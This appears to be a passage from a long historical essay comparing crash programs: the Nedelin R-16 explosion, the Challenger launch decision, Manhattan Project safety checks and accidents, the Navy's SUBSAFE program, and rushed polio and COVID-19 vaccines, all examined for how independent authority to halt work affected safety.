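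Crews fueled the R-16 on October 23 and soon found a leak of about 145 drops a minute. Managers accepted the leak as long as a chemical unit kept it contained. That evening operators sent a command to burst membranes in the second stage, but a faulty control panel burst membranes in the first stage instead. Minutes later, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves. The device that distributed the missile's electrical power also failed, and engineers found melted insulation and a short circuit.

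The managers chose to repair the missile with more than 120 tons of propellant on board rather than drain it and lose it.

### The switch that lit the engine

By October 24 the engineers no longer trusted the control panel, so they used separate batteries to burst the second-stage membranes. That left only one valve between the propellants and the second-stage engine.

Another device sent the electrical commands for the flight in a fixed order, like the timer on a washing machine. Tests had left it in its post-launch position, and someone had to return it to zero. Resetting it would have been harmless with the missile's power off, but the crew had already switched on the batteries. On its way back to zero, the device sent the command that opened the valve. The designers had included that command as a backup for starting the second stage in flight. At 6:45 p.m., about half an hour before the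 planned launch, the second-stage engine lit and burned through the first-stage tank below it.

RussianSpaceWeb describes the device's position as an oversight that the crew noticed late. According to KPI's account, the State Commission, which oversaw the test, had ordered the reset that afternoon as a precaution against more false commands, and had forgotten that the crew would have connected the batteries by then. If so, a safety measure caused the explosion because nobody had checked it against the rest of the countdown. Checking would have been hard, since crews were running several tests at once. One witness recalled that the engineer carrying the only draft of the wiring diagram could not get permission to enter the pad.

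### Why so many people were there

The rules required everyone without an essential job to leave before fueling, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The next day the commission's members gathered at an observation point 800 meters away. When they heard of another 30-minute delay, Nedelin drove to the pad to find out what was wrong, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 meters from the missile. By the time of the explosion about 250 people were nearby, including one who worked on a different missile and had come to get Nedelin's signature.

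Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette. Two of the colleagues with him hoped to persuade him to postpone the launch.

The crowd made the death toll much higher, though it did not cause the explosion. That December an American Titan missile blew up in California while a crew was lowering it into its silo, and nobody was hurt. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* points out that the US Air Force limited who could be near a fueled rocket. Such a rule protects people even from faults engineers did not foresee.

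Estimates of the number killed at Baikonur mostly range from 60 to 150. An official list from that week records 74 dead and 49 injured. Another 16 people died of their injuries and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. *Nedelin Disaster* (Yoon, 2004) gives a total of about 122 because it counts 48 later deaths instead of 16. The graves don't show which total is right. A memorial at Baikonur names 54 people, but officials sent many other bodies home. RussianSpaceWeb reports that 84 soldiers and officers lie in the mass grave, although its own total includes only 74 military dead. The fire left many bodies unrecognizable, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking the lists while witnesses were still alive.

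### A deadline the program didn't need

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), which draws on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, the R-16 was ahead of schedule. Its first launch was due in July 1961, but Nedelin wanted to fly it before November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Yangel's bureau was also competing with the bureau of Sergei Korolev, who had designed the R-7.

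Draining the missile would have meant missing the anniversary, but a month's delay would still have left the program more than half a year ahead of its official date. The explosion delayed the program by more than three months, yet the next R-16 still flew on February 2, 1961, five months before the original deadline.

Nedelin was under pressure from above. He reported to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, every day, and witnesses remembered at least two calls from the Kremlin on October 24 asking when the missile would fly. But Nedelin and Yangel had chosen the November date themselves, as a present for Khrushchev. Bursting the membranes then added a physical deadline to the political one, because the seals were now corroding.

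### Who could have stopped the launch

Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the test range, was responsible for enforcing the rule about clearing the pad. But Nedelin was his superior, and Gerchik felt unable to order him away. Gerchik later said that his team had proposed draining the missile and that the leadership refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no time for such things in a nuclear war.

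The State Commission could also have halted the work. Nedelin chaired it, Yangel and Gerchik were his deputies, and the other members included the designers of the engines, the control system and the launch pad. So the people judging whether the missile was ready had built it, ordered it or worked for the man who wanted it launched.

Lorenzo von Matterhorn's forum post *The Nedelin Catastrophe* retells Chertok's account of the commission's meeting. Only one officer, Lieutenant Colonel Titov, recommended draining the missile and sending it back to the factory. Nobody supported him, and Nedelin declared that the nation was waiting. When General Andrei Sokolov later suggested moving away from the missile, Nedelin called him a coward. Sokolov left for Moscow, which probably saved his life. The story is second-hand, and Chertok worked for Yangel's rival Korolev, so he may have been quicker to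 see the R-16 team's faults. But the story fits Gerchik's claim that someone proposed draining the missile.

None of these accounts mentions a threat of arrest. The objectors faced a superior's anger and an accusation of cowardice, which would be hard for any officer to bear. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* that Soviet culture and politics were primary causes. That is probably true but incomplete, because many launches under the same culture killed no one. In this case, Nedelin's presence at the pad mattered more, because everyone with the authority to enforce the rules was his subordinate.

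### A quick inquiry and a long silence

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, a senior official who later led the country, to investigate. Brezhnev's group arrived the next morning, and he told the staff it would not punish anyone because "all guilty had been punished already". The group found that the control system's design had allowed the valve to open during preparations, and that resetting the device before switching on the power would have prevented the fire. It also concluded that the managers had been overconfident and made decisions without thorough analysis. According to Yoon, it blamed the high death toll on people who ignored the safety rules or failed to enforce them.

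The diagnosis was reasonable, even though several of the investigators were senior officials in the Soviet missile industry. But they also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing to resume in November, a timetable nearly as hurried as Nedelin's.

In practice the program took longer. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile* describes how a new chief designer improved the control system and Sokolov, whom Nedelin had called a coward, replaced him as chairman. Sokolov made named individuals responsible for technical problems and had crews document every operation in the assembly building. The February flight still failed when the second stage lost control, and the missile crashed north of Tomsk in Siberia. In 1961, only two of the first 12 flights went roughly as planned, compared with eight of the last ten. The program could learn from its failures, but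 it needed a year of test flights to produce the missile Nedelin had hoped to show off in November.

The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the victims' relatives to tell the same story. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemicals had poisoned its patients, and the doctors had to ask several times. When Boltenko arrived at Baikonur in 1964, a former classmate told him about the accident and warned him not to talk about it.

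An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion in December 1960, but outsiders had trouble working out which rocket it was. Oberg (1990), in *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, admits he had thought it was bound for Mars. Khrushchev's memoirs did not clear up the confusion, since Time's *On Soviet Missile Development* presents the rocket as one of Korolev's. The first account in the official Soviet press appeared in the magazine *Ogonyok* in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

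An open report might have prevented some later accidents, but it is hard to say how many. On October 24, 1963, a fire in a missile silo at Baikonur killed eight people, but it was caused by a high concentration of oxygen and had nothing to do with the R-16's wiring. The main lesson of 1960, to keep people away from a fueled rocket, was already in the rules, but a published report would have shown engineers elsewhere what happened when a marshal ignored them. It might also have helped a junior officer to insist on clearing a pad. Staff at the Baikonur museum told Oberg about many other hidden explosions and deaths, and he suspected that officials had ordered the staff to destroy some of the records. If he was right, nobody will be able to work out all the harm the secrecy did.

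### The night before Challenger

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. When a booster ignited, the joints flexed and the rings had to move quickly to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

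On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and its O-rings had let soot through. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the telephone conference held that evening. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the manufacturer's advice. According to the report, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, remarked that with that limit they might not be able to launch until April.

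Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both stopped when they saw they were not getting through. Then a senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

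Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that a shuttle was ready to fly. That evening it had to prove that the shuttle was not ready, and it couldn't. Boisjoly had no measurements showing at what temperature the seal would fail, although he had been trying to get the relevant data since October. The change in the burden of proof decided the outcome, because the evidence was too weak to prove either claim.

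### What the record of earlier flights showed

NASA replied to Boisjoly that soot had also passed the O-rings on a launch at 75°F, so damage didn't seem to depend on temperature. But this compared only flights with damage, and the Rogers Commission later included the undamaged ones. All four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be less than 1 in 250. The participants had made the mistake that Geddes found in studies of economic growth, leaving out the cases where nothing unusual had happened.

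The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a similar disagreement about the risk of losing a shuttle. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the lower figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle's record could not settle this disagreement. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle program's 25th flight, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. If the managers were right, it was nearly 100 percent. The 24 successes therefore favored the managers' estimate only slightly, even though the two estimates differed a thousandfold. The program eventually lost two shuttles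 in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

### Broken rules or normal procedure?

The Rogers Commission emphasized failures of communication. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring had failed on an earlier flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials responsible for approving the launch, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. They also never heard about the argument with Thiokol, because Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell them. The commission thought Moore and Aldrich would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission also found that NASA had been cutting safety programs while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building.

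The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed procedure, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken the rules to keep to a schedule. When engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring, they analyzed it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. After the next safe flight, damage of that kind counted as normal, so only something worse would cause alarm. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

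The commission's evidence supports much of her argument. Boisjoly's main chart that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation, where it had helped explain why the shuttle could keep flying. He testified that he had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures despite the damage. Even the engineer who fought hardest against the launch had accepted a seal that didn't work as designed. During the private discussion, Thiokol's managers took comfort from tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them. Feynman objected to this kind of reasoning because the designers had never intended the rings to erode.

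Vaughan better explains how NASA came to fly with damaged seals in 1985. The commission's account seems stronger for the evening before the launch, when NASA's managers reversed the usual burden of proof and Reinartz kept the dispute from his superiors. Vaughan replied that Reinartz had not broken the reporting rules, since Thiokol had by then approved the launch. If so, the rules themselves allowed a serious objection to go unreported to senior managers.

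The two explanations call for different remedies. Stricter enforcement can help if managers break the rules, but not if following the rules gradually leads them to accept damage. The launch constraint was supposed to stop flights, but the booster project's manager could waive it himself. It would have been a better safeguard if waiving it had required consent from someone outside the project.

Normalization of deviance explains Baikonur less well than Challenger. The R-16 had never flown, so its crew had no successful flights that could have made leaks and false commands seem normal. Nedelin's managers accepted a series of new faults in about a day.

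### What publication changed

The commission published its findings after four months. Its members included outsiders such as Feynman, and it printed conflicting testimony. Readers could see who had objected, what evidence they had, and who had overruled them. Ten years later, Vaughan could use the commission's records to dispute its conclusions. By contrast, witnesses to the Baikonur explosion had no public report to correct, and accounts still disagree about whether the fatal reset was an oversight or an order.

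Publicity also gave critics some protection. Morton Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had argued against the launch, after he testified to the commission. The company reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress.

But NASA did not fully learn from what it had published. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

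## Crash programs that kept their checks: the atomic bomb, submarines and vaccines

About six months before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA began studying how the US Navy kept its submarines from sinking. The Navy built and ran them in secret, under central direction and in competition with the Soviet Union, but it had not lost any submarine certified under the safety program it began in 1963. The Manhattan Project and the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had much tighter deadlines, and they also caught many of their errors in time. None of the three has a clean record, and an earlier vaccine that the government licensed in a hurry in 1955 paralyzed children.

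### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger explosion by fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Teller realized that the bomb's heat might also start fusion in the air or the sea. If each reaction released enough heat to cause others, the fire would spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that not everyone in the group took the idea seriously. But Oppenheimer reported it to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the physicists immediately began calculating whether this could happen.

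They compared how fast very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse with how fast it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Nobody knew how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei would react whenever they collided hard enough and would release as much energy as possible. Even at the most dangerous temperature, the air lost about 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report on the work, which added that only a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic meters could heat the air to that temperature.

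That report came after the first bomb test, but the physicists had settled the question earlier. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, credits Emil Konopinski with showing that ignition could not happen. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, agreed in an interview quoted in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* that he had been completely certain. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

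*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that the 1946 analysis contains no estimate of the risk and nothing from which anyone could derive one. Yet in a popular version of the story, the scientists knew of a small risk and went ahead anyway. That version comes from an interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

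Ord, who gives the physicists credit for checking, objects more convincingly that secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that people who badly wanted their country to have the bomb might not have looked hard enough for reasons to stop. He also doubts that the calculation was as reliable as it seemed. In 1954 Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb, expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

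The two calculations handled ignorance in opposite ways, which weakens the comparison. Before Castle Bravo, the scientists assumed that a poorly understood reaction would not happen, while in the ignition study they assumed that one would happen as often as possible. An overlooked reaction could still have made either calculation wrong, and the 1946 report called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Ord suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem separately while a "red team" looked for the best arguments against going ahead, and both teams could have kept the secret.

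### Parallel designs and an ally's correction

The project also guarded against choosing the wrong design. A bomb could use either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor produces from the rest. Like Nelson's air force, but with an enormous budget, the project pursued both options, along with several methods of separating uranium-235. It finished the first bomb of each type within three days of the other.

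*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* reproduces a list of planning questions that covered the probability of a failure or a "fizzle" and precautions for dangerous experiments. The plutonium bomb was harder to design than the uranium bomb because explosives had to squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. So the project used some of its scarce plutonium on a full test, called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. It did not run a full test of the uranium bomb before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

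One of the worst early mistakes lasted until foreigners pointed it out. For two years American scientists considered only uranium bombs that used slow neutrons, the particles that split uranium nuclei. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. British scientists worked out that fast neutrons would solve the problem and sent a report to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, who led the American program, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British program, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had answered. The mistake was made before the crash program began, while a small, slow committee was in charge, so haste can't have caused it. German scientists made a similar mistake when they measured how well graphite slowed neutrons, but they had no ally to correct them and never found out.

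### Green water at Oak Ridge

Secrecy within the project nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The Army wanted to keep all information about the bomb at Los Alamos, and most people at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that his colleague Emilio Segrè had to insist on visiting, because the workers kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong. Segrè saw them wheeling along a large container of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

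The Army had thought about this danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, perhaps 20 kg, and that Oak Ridge would never have that much purified material in the plant. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Feynman recalled that in water a tenth of the amount needed for a bomb, or even a hundredth (about 2 kg or 200 grams), could start a chain reaction. The reaction would not destroy the town, but its radiation could kill anyone nearby.

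According to Feynman, the Army first complained that Segrè's visit had upset people. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos then calculated how much uranium could safely be brought together, one group working on solutions and the other on dry powder. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the results and named the technically able people who had to attend. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless those people were told (quoted in Chemjobber, 2013).

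The Army gave way. Feynman was a practiced storyteller and may have embellished some details, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also describes him helping Oak Ridge's engineers work out how to store the material safely. The outcome depended a good deal on luck, since Segrè had gone to correct some measurements, not to look for hazards. It also depended on Oppenheimer, who was too important to ignore and was willing to say in advance that he would not take the blame.

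### Two deaths after the surrender

Los Alamos was less careful with its own experiments. To find out how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, physicists added pieces, or surrounded the metal with material that reflected neutrons back into it, until the reaction almost started. Some of their equipment shut down automatically if there were too many neutrons, but they built other assemblies by hand with no safety device.

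*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) describes four accidents, including two that nobody classed at the time as criticality accidents, meaning unintended chain reactions. In February 1945 an experiment released far more energy than expected and damaged the uranium. In June a plastic box holding 35.4 kg of uranium leaked while its tank was filling with water, and a chain reaction began. People received nonfatal radiation doses, and the uranium was back in use three days later.

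On August 21, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a plutonium sphere when one fell onto it. He pushed it away but died 28 days later. He was working alone at night, against the rules, according to a colleague's recollection in *Critical Assemblies* (2021). The laboratory recorded this as its first such accident, although it was the third.

The fourth accident involved the same sphere. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating an experiment, lowering a beryllium half-shell over the plutonium and using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The shell slipped, and he died nine days later. *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021) describes his lax attitude to safety. At Oak Ridge he had once swum in a reactor pool over a weekend to repair an experiment. Fermi had warned him that he had "perhaps an even chance" of surviving his work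 at Los Alamos, and Slotin was shaken but continued. He led the group that did these experiments, so it was his responsibility to forbid this one.

*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* defends the experimenters on the grounds that thousands of troops were dying each day in 1945. That urgency may explain the first two accidents. But Japan announced its surrender on August 15, six days before Daghlian's accident and nine months before Slotin's, so the experimenters kept the habits of a crash program after the wartime deadline had passed.

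After Slotin's death, the laboratory required physicists to run experiments remotely unless a chain reaction could start only if several independent, improbable accidents happened together. It also required written procedures and two independent safety devices on every assembly. Since then, only one other accident of this kind has killed anyone in the United States. Remote operation made the experiments safer without requiring experimenters to be more cautious than Slotin.

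### Objections to using the bomb

Teller and Segrè were listened to because they were pointing out technical problems. Scientists who questioned the purpose of the bomb had much less success. Many had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had given up its bomb program in 1942. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the project's leaders came to assume that they would use the first bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and how their attention shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on the bomb, and secrecy was the justification for keeping the group so small.

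Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade President Roosevelt to support research on it. In July 1945 he organized a petition asking the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race before using the bomb. The petition went through official channels and never reached President Truman. Wellerstein writes that people in power never took similar proposals from scientists in Chicago seriously. The physicist Niels Bohr did interest Roosevelt in a plan to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner, but Winston Churchill rejected it.

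The leaders treated these critics differently for understandable reasons. Segrè's warning helped them get a working bomb, and they could check it by calculation. Szilard was asking them to consider not using the weapon they had spent about $2 billion to build, a question no calculation could settle. Truman never saw the petition, so he didn't overrule it, though in wartime an elected president may have good reasons to overrule his scientists on such a question. The project's record on technical criticism, which was good except in some of its own experiments, is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar program would listen to people who thought it should stop.

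### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, U.S. Navy*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and the spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but ice blocked the pipes.

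The shipyard had been warned about Thresher's silver-brazed joints, about 3,000 of which were exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, about 420 joints were substandard. The inspection worked, but nothing required the yard to act on the result before Thresher went back to sea.

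The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and within two months it created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or let it recover from flooding. Other programs handle weapons, fires and the reactor, so nobody can trade watertightness against something else.

For each of these parts, the shipyard has to produce written evidence about its design, material, construction and testing. A worker who makes a weld signs a form certifying that it meets the requirements, and the Navy keeps the record for the submarine's whole life. If the record is missing, the part doesn't qualify, even if the welder did the job perfectly.

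Three Navy offices share control. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the standards, and only its designated experts can approve an exception. A safety office audits the work. Before a submarine can go to sea for trials, the program manager must present the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt certification until the Navy resolves a problem. A second review follows the trials. A briefing published by the National Academies calls this division of authority a "separation of powers". NASA (2002) noticed that the Navy granted few exceptions and checked compliance independently of program managers. By contrast, before the Challenger accident, NASA's booster manager had waived his own restriction on launches six times.

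All three offices belong to the Navy, so an admiral who wanted a submarine quickly could still pressure them. But the safety office and the technical authority don't work for the program manager, who can't quietly change a standard to meet the schedule.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause the program would not have prevented. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine was lost in the program's first 50 years.

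A drop from 13 expected losses to one is too large to be chance, but certification may not explain all of it. Submarines were much more dangerous in 1915 than in 1963, so losses might have kept falling without it. Comparing losses per submarine in each decade would be fairer. SUBSAFE is also better evidence about secrecy and central control than about haste, because although the Navy was competing with the Soviet Union, the program was a permanent routine with no single final deadline.

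The program also deteriorated. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. This resembles the process Vaughan described at NASA, but the Navy discovered the decline without losing a submarine. It had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in 1985, before Challenger. In yearly training, staff still listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

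### A polio vaccine that passed its tests

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In April 1955, after a successful trial, the US government licensed it within a day, under political pressure to release it quickly. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, still contained live virus. The government had relied on the manufacturers' own tests, although the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had warned about the process for killing the virus.

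*Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that the batches had passed the required safety tests. A test can easily miss a rare defect. Suppose that one dose in 1,000 contains live virus and the manufacturer tests 100 doses. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A batch of 100,000 doses will therefore probably pass, and about 100 children will receive live virus.

*Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* reports 220,000 infections, 164 people paralyzed and 10 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received the contaminated vaccine and 200 were permanently disabled. The 220,000 infections presumably include people who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

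*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of the physician Paul Offit's book, emphasizes that the incident had several causes, including a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not fully understand. The successful trial had shown that properly made vaccine was safe, but it could not show that every factory would make it properly, and the government rushed the work of checking that. A private company made the contaminated vaccine, but the government accepted the company's own tests in place of an independent check.

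Correction was quick once children fell ill. Cutter's vaccine was off the market by April 27, about two weeks after licensing, and the disaster led to modern rules for making vaccines. But the authorities kept cases linked to another manufacturer, Wyeth, confidential.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the program saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. It supported six vaccines that used several different technologies, so that one failure would not end the whole effort. Companies began mass production during their trials, and in some cases the government bore the financial risk. If a vaccine had failed, the factories would have had to throw away their stock,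 which would have wasted a lot of money but harmed no one.

Some shortcuts did reduce what the companies knew at each stage. Companies normally complete certain animal safety studies before giving a vaccine to people. At least half of these companies did not, and instead relied on data from similar vaccines or ran the animal studies alongside the first human trials. They also began their large trials before the small ones had ended. One company spent three weeks on a data review that might normally take six months.

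But every company still tested its vaccine on a small group for safety and immune response before moving to thousands of people. Pfizer's large trial had about 44,000 volunteers and Moderna's about 30,000. Half of the volunteers received a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the staff treating them knew who had. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162).

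Monitoring boards whose members did not work for the companies could see the results for each group during the trials, and could recommend stopping a trial if the vaccine seemed dangerous. Two companies paused trials over safety concerns in the middle of the pandemic and shortly before a presidential election. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. The American trial resumed about six weeks later, after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed the data. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial in October because of an unexplained illness.

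The election on November 3 also caused a dispute over how long to watch for side effects. Before authorizing a vaccine, the FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers in its trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose. This requirement would make authorization before the election practically impossible. The White House held up the FDA's guidance, which President Trump suggested was politically motivated. On October 6 the FDA published the standard in documents for its outside advisory committee, and the White House then cleared the guidance. Pfizer announced its first results six days after the election, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December.

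The two-month rule was a compromise. GAO notes that an application for a full license typically includes at least six months of follow-up, although most side effects appear within six or seven weeks. The FDA shortened the observation period for the emergency but resisted shortening it further to suit the election. The agency was not completely independent, because it belongs to the department that was running Warp Speed with the military. Publishing the standard helped, since anyone could then see whether the government was ignoring it.

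Even a longer trial would have missed some rare reactions. After the vaccines' release, doctors reported 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. A rate of 11.1 per million people would produce about a quarter of a case among the roughly 22,000 people vaccinated in the trial. The trial had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Only monitoring after release could find the problem, and it did so within weeks. The government then added warnings about allergic reactions.

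Warp Speed delivered its first doses on time but fell far behind its production goal, with 63.7 million doses released by the end of January 2021.

### The cases side by side

The table treats the Los Alamos experiments separately from the bomb's design, because different people controlled them.

| Case | Deadline | Secrecy | Who could stop the work | How quickly reality exposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
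| Design of the atomic bomb | Before Germany had one and before the war ended | Extreme, even between sites | The project's leaders and the president | At once in a full test, though too late if the air had ignited |
| Los Alamos experiments, 1945–46 | The same until August 1945, then none | Extreme | Mostly the experimenter | Almost instantly |
| Submarines under SUBSAFE | Delivery schedules | High toward outsiders | Any of three separate offices | Possibly years later, in a deep dive |
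| Cutter's polio vaccine | Intense public demand | Some cases kept confidential | Government officials and the company | About two weeks |
| Operation Warp Speed | First doses by January 2021 | Trial results hidden until analysis, then public | The FDA and the companies, advised by independent boards | Weeks for common side effects, months for effectiveness, after release for rare reactions |

Deadlines don't distinguish the successes from the failures. Both vaccines were urgent, and Slotin died when there was no deadline. Secrecy did the most harm at Oak Ridge, where it hid a danger from the people handling the material, but in Warp Speed, hiding the results from trial staff improved the evidence.

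An explanation based on independent authority to stop the work fits the record more closely. The Navy and Warp Speed had that independence, while Slotin supervised himself and Cutter's own tests cleared its vaccine. The design of the bomb is the main exception, because only the leaders who wanted the bomb could halt the work. But they had a strong interest in honest technical reports, since a dud would have embarrassed them within weeks.

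### Were these cases chosen because they succeeded?

To a large extent they were, but even one success counts against the claim that speed and central direction are enough to cause failure. Warp Speed had both and still ran large trials, paused them and missed a politically valuable date. To keep the claim, critics of crash programs have to add a condition, such as punishing people who object or having no one who can say no.

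Some of the comparisons also avoid part of the selection problem because they involve similar activities. Los Alamos did the same kind of experiment before and after 1946, and the American government hurried out vaccines in both 1955 and 2020. But institutions usually reform after a disaster, and if accidents happen at random, the years after an unusually bad one will tend to look better even if the new rules do nothing. The Navy's 48 years of earlier losses make that unlikely for submarines, but Los Alamos had only two fatal accidents to compare with what came later.

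The ignition calculation has a more serious selection problem. If the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have survived to write about it, so every history we can read is of a test that went well. Trinity's success is therefore no evidence that the check was adequate. Any such evidence has to come from the calculation itself, including the physicists' decision to deliberately overestimate the danger.

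## Experiments on dissent and independent checking

Experimenters can put many people in the same situation, change one condition for a randomly chosen half, and count how many speak up. Historians can't make such comparisons, for example by rerunning the Trinity test with a second team checking the calculations. Most of the experiments described here used students, or doctors in simulators, but one used real factories and auditors whose income depended on the outcome.

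### A wrong answer that everyone else gives

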